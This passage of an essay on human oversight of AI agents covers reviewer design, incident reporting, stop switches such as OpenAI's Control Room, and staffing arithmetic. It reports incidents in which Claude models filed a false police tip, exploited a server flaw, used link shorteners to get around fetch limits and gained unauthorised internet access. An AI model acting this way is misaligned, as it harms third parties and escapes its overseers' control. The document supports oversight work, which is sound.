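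A second person's signature adds little if they copy the first person's decision, as many nurses seem to have done in hospital double checks. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest that overseers record their own view before seeing an agent's recommendation, which leaves a record that others can audit. The same method would work for two people considering a change to the rules.

### Permitting an action

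Software should permit routine actions. Who should decide the rest depends on what is in doubt.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend role separation, meaning that whoever oversees an agent should not benefit when its output is approved. Applied strictly, this would stop a programmer from approving a coding agent's commands, even though the programmer knows best what the agent was supposed to do. One solution is to ask two people different questions and let either of them refuse the action. The user says whether they wanted it. If the action is irreversible or affects outsiders, a reviewer with no stake in the work also says whether it is acceptable.

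When two people share oversight, each may assume that the other is checking properly. Giving them separate questions to answer reduces this risk, because neither can answer for the other. It also helps if both expect feedback on their own decisions, as in Cymek's experiments.

Reviewers also need time away from reviewing. Mitchell and colleagues suggest three ways to provide it:

- **Breaks:** the organisation limits how long anyone reviews without stopping.
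- **Rotation:** people move between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and doing it without.
- **Shifts:** several people share a long or high-stakes job so that each can rest.

Rotation is meant to preserve skill as well as attention. Mitchell and colleagues build on Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation leaves operators out of practice for the rare moments when they have to take over. A programmer who spends three days a week reviewing an agent's code might write code without AI on a fourth. The organisation could also plant errors in the agent's work and give a break, a different task or more training to anyone who misses them.

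A reviewer who has just rotated in won't know what the agent did last week. Twitch teams deal with a similar problem by keeping shared logs. A company could do the same, and could also avoid replacing all its reviewers on the same day.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that measuring reviewers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance, that employers may use the data in performance reviews, and that reviewers may change how they work to score well. For example, a reviewer judged on time per request could leave each one open for longer. An employer could share the results of planted-error tests with the reviewer and whoever plans the rota, but not with the person who sets the reviewer's pay.

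Mitchell and colleagues didn't test these measures on overseers of AI agents. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise a series of actions. This is a good reason to expect overseeing agents to be harder than judging search results. But much of their evidence that AI use erodes people's skills comes from self-reports and early studies, so the case for breaks and shifts is stronger than the case for rotation to preserve skill.

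Careless approvals may also affect future agents. If a developer counts each approval as a success when training its models, the models may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people accept. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a possible feedback loop and recommend checking approvals against independent measures of how well people review.

### Watching, and reporting what went wrong

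Anyone affected by an agent should be able to report it, and software should continuously check the agent's records. But one named person at a time should be responsible for responding to reports and alerts, because people in a group can easily leave them for somebody else to handle.

A false tip to the police in Philadelphia shows why the organisation running an agent has to take most of the responsibility. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, as it had been assigned to do. One page belonged to a police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a form saying it might have information about a case. The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October,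 according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

The police had little chance of discovering the truth themselves. They could find the tip in their records once they knew about it, but until then it was just more spam to them. Anthropic had the records that could connect the tip to a model.

Besides the tip, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other misbehaviour. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on what it could fetch. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. It notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House.

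More serious incidents also went unnoticed. Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests because a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of the models' work and found three such incidents. The office of US Representative Casar noted in a letter to the company that the earliest had gone undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic had started its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

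That search missed some transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while preparing material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and they showed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Simple checks for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

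People could not have done this search alone, because reading 9.2 million transcripts at one minute each would take about 77 years of full-time work. The search found four known incidents again, but that is only limited evidence that it would catch unfamiliar ones, especially since Claude was reviewing records of other Claude models. Another company's disclosure and the preparations for an outside evaluator both helped where Anthropic's routine monitoring had not. This is a strong argument for letting outsiders monitor agents too.

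Finding a problem and reporting it should be separate duties with separate deadlines. Someone outside the team that ran the agent should decide whom to tell, because the team has an incentive to call the problem minor. If the affected party could act on the information, for example by correcting a police record, the company should tell them within days and investigate the details afterwards.

One objection is that companies would flood others with trivial notices. They could avoid this by grouping minor cases into a regular summary. Another objection is that publicity could help attackers. Anthropic withheld the names of the affected organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That risk is a reason to delay publishing some details, but not to delay telling the victim.

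Continuous monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much as the work it monitors, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. A company with less dangerous agents could reasonably monitor only those that can spend money, reach the internet or change important records.

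### Stopping an agent

Anyone on duty should be able to stop an agent without asking permission, and so should monitoring software. Restarting it should require someone else.

OpenAI has built a central way to stop models in its own research. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks every research job that uses a model and can cut off the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It works roughly as follows, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026):

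1. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the models under training.
2. If they detect a problem, they raise an alert or pause the job, depending on the risk.
3. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its identification number to Control Room.
4. The next time the job asks for output from a model, the software checks that number and refuses.

The delay of up to 35 seconds arises because the software temporarily stores earlier permissions. OpenAI is working to make the stop immediate.

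The 35 seconds begin only after a person or system decides to stop the job. In *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, Olivier (2026) reports an earlier case at OpenAI in which an alert failed to bring about the expected stop. According to eWeek, the company's newer rules stop the job unless staff confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If an agent that acts every ten seconds kept running while staff investigated, it could take 180 more actions in that half hour, compared with three in 35 seconds.

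If a model in one of Anthropic's tests aggressively probes its environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access, software blocks the action and ends the task before alerting a person (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*). Stopping the task before investigating makes sense when the possible harm is serious and the work can wait.

A central system for stopping agents is also a single point of failure. OpenAI designed its own, Control Room, so that if it breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. A failure therefore delays research instead of removing the protection.

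More than one person can control a central switch. To avoid what happened at r/Art, a company could give every overseer on duty access to the switch and prevent any of them from removing the others' access. OpenAI owns the switch and the models, so the public may still need someone outside the company, such as a regulator, who can order a stop.

Some false stops are worth accepting, although critics usually object that nervous or spiteful employees will stop agents for no good reason. If a needless stop wastes $100 of work and ignoring a real problem costs $10,000, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real problem is above about 1%. Managers should examine patterns, such as one employee repeatedly stopping a rival department's agent, but they shouldn't punish honest mistakes. Designers should provide a safe stopping point in advance for jobs that are dangerous to interrupt.

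Restarting an agent needs more care than stopping it, because whatever caused the stop may still be present. The person who approves a restart should know why the agent stopped and should not be waiting for its output. A company can also restart work gradually. OpenAI paused research runs in 2026 and then cleared them to resume one workload at a time, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

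### Undoing what an agent did

The person responsible for the affected system should usually decide whether to reverse an agent's actions, because they know where the backups are and what else depends on the files. The overseer who stopped the agent may know neither, and a hasty reversal could destroy a colleague's later work or the evidence of what went wrong. Saving a copy of the current state first preserves both, though it takes time.

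A single organisation often cannot undo what an AI agent has done. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that a single organisation governs, agents from several organisations that share agreed rules, and agents on the open internet with no common authority. A company can stop its own agent in all three settings. But if the agent has sent a mistaken order to a supplier, and the supplier's agent has already bought the parts, the company needs the supplier's cooperation to undo the order. Companies whose agents deal with each other regularly should therefore agree beforehand who can cancel a transaction, how long they have to do so, and who pays.

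### Hearing appeals

Appeals should go to someone who neither runs the agent nor approved the action. Anyone affected should be able to appeal, including people with no account or contract with the company, so agents need to name the responsible organisation when they submit a form or send a message. If the false murder tip had included a contact address, anyone who opened it could have asked about it in July.

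The person hearing the appeal needs the power to pause the activity and order a correction. Otherwise they can only pass the complaint back to the team that caused it. They should also be able to ask the people who set the agent's rules to reconsider them, but they don't need the power to rewrite the rules themselves.

Independent reviewers will know less about the work and take longer, as happened with Croatian Wikipedia. The team that ran the agent can supply the facts and explain its original decision, as long as the reviewers make the final one. A company that receives many hopeless or abusive appeals could use a system like AppealMod to screen them. Small companies with nobody independent to spare could share a reviewer.

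### Appointing and removing overseers

Senior management will normally appoint overseers, since it is responsible for the company's conduct. But a project's manager shouldn't be able to remove an overseer for stopping that project's agent. Removing an overseer should require a written reason and the agreement of someone outside the manager's chain of command.

Fixed terms would also help, as would limits on how many agents one person oversees and a record of decisions that other employees can read. Moderation offers examples of all these checks, but little evidence of how well they work. Staggering the terms would prevent a new manager from replacing all the overseers at once.

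Companies may object that this protects bad overseers. Someone who approves dangerous actions, or stops harmless ones out of spite, could remain in the job for weeks while others discuss the case. Companies can address this by treating the two powers separately. A manager could immediately suspend an overseer's power to approve actions, because that only restricts the agent further. Taking away the power to stop agents would still require two people. In the meantime, colleagues could reverse a needless stop through the normal restart procedure.

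### A worked example: 2,000 actions a day

Suppose a retailer's agents issue refunds, change orders and write to suppliers, taking 2,000 consequential actions a day. Software scores each one for risk and escalates the riskiest 3%, or 60 actions, to a person. Fifteen of those are large or irreversible, so two people review each of them separately, which brings the day's total to 75 reviews.

Each reviewer can do 25 careful reviews a day, at 15 minutes each, so the company needs three reviewers, and they have no spare capacity. These numbers are invented, and the right limit for a real team would depend on its work.

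This arrangement is fragile even when everybody is present. If each action independently has a 3% chance of escalation, nearly half the days will have more than 60 escalations, and about one day in ten will have 70 or more. The table shows what happens when a reviewer is absent or the volume doubles. The last column assumes that two people still review a quarter of the escalated actions.

| Situation | Reviews needed | Reviews available | Left over each day | Share of actions the team could handle |
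|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 75 | 75 | 0 | 3% |
| One reviewer absent | 75 | 50 | 25 | 2% |
| Volume doubles | 150 | 75 | 75 | 1.5% |
| Both | 150 | 50 | 100 | 1% |

If one reviewer is away for five working days, 125 reviews will be waiting when they return. The three reviewers can then only keep up with new cases, so the backlog will remain until they have some quiet days or extra help. Dropping the second reviews would save 15 a day, which still leaves the team ten short each day. The two remaining reviewers could do all 75 by spending 10 minutes on each instead of 15. But each would then do 37 or 38 reviews a day, and in Turan's model, with a capacity of 25, the last of these would be about three quarters as reliable as the first.

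If three reviewers are needed each day and each person is absent one day in ten, independently of the others, adding a fourth person to a team of three cuts the share of days it is short-staffed from 27% to about 5%. If the agents work every day of the week, there are 21 review shifts to fill, so the company would need at least five people working five days each, before allowing for holidays.

When all four are present, they could use the 25 spare reviews to check a random sample of the 1,940 actions that the software let through. They would soon find a common mistake this way, but a rare one could take much longer. If one in every 1,000 of those actions were harmful, the sample would include one about every 40 days. Planted errors would test the software's response to rare dangers more quickly.

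Doubling the volume of work is harder to handle than a reviewer's absence, because the company can start new agents much faster than it can train three more reviewers. Whoever adds agents should therefore need confirmation that there are enough people to review the agents' work.

### Who may change the threshold?

A manager with a growing backlog will be tempted to raise the risk score at which the software escalates an action. On the day one reviewer is absent, cutting escalations from 3% to 2% of actions would let the remaining staff keep up, but it would also let through 20 actions that a person would have reviewed the day before. Raising the threshold widens the agents' permissions, so it should require approval from the same two people as any other widening.

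The reviewers shouldn't be able to raise the threshold on their own either, since they would be reducing their own workload. Any one of them should be able to lower it, slow the agents down or stop them. With two reviewers present, the company could keep the 3% threshold by limiting the agents to about 1,330 actions.

If the retailer can't cut its agents' work by a third whenever someone is sick, it can agree on a fallback in advance. Two people could approve a list of actions that may go ahead without review on short-staffed days, such as refunds under $20, where the company can afford mistakes. Large payments and messages to suppliers would still wait for review.

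The fallback should expire at the end of the day, and a reviewer should later check a sample of what it let through. If the third reviewer is still away the next morning, the same two people have to decide whether to renew it.
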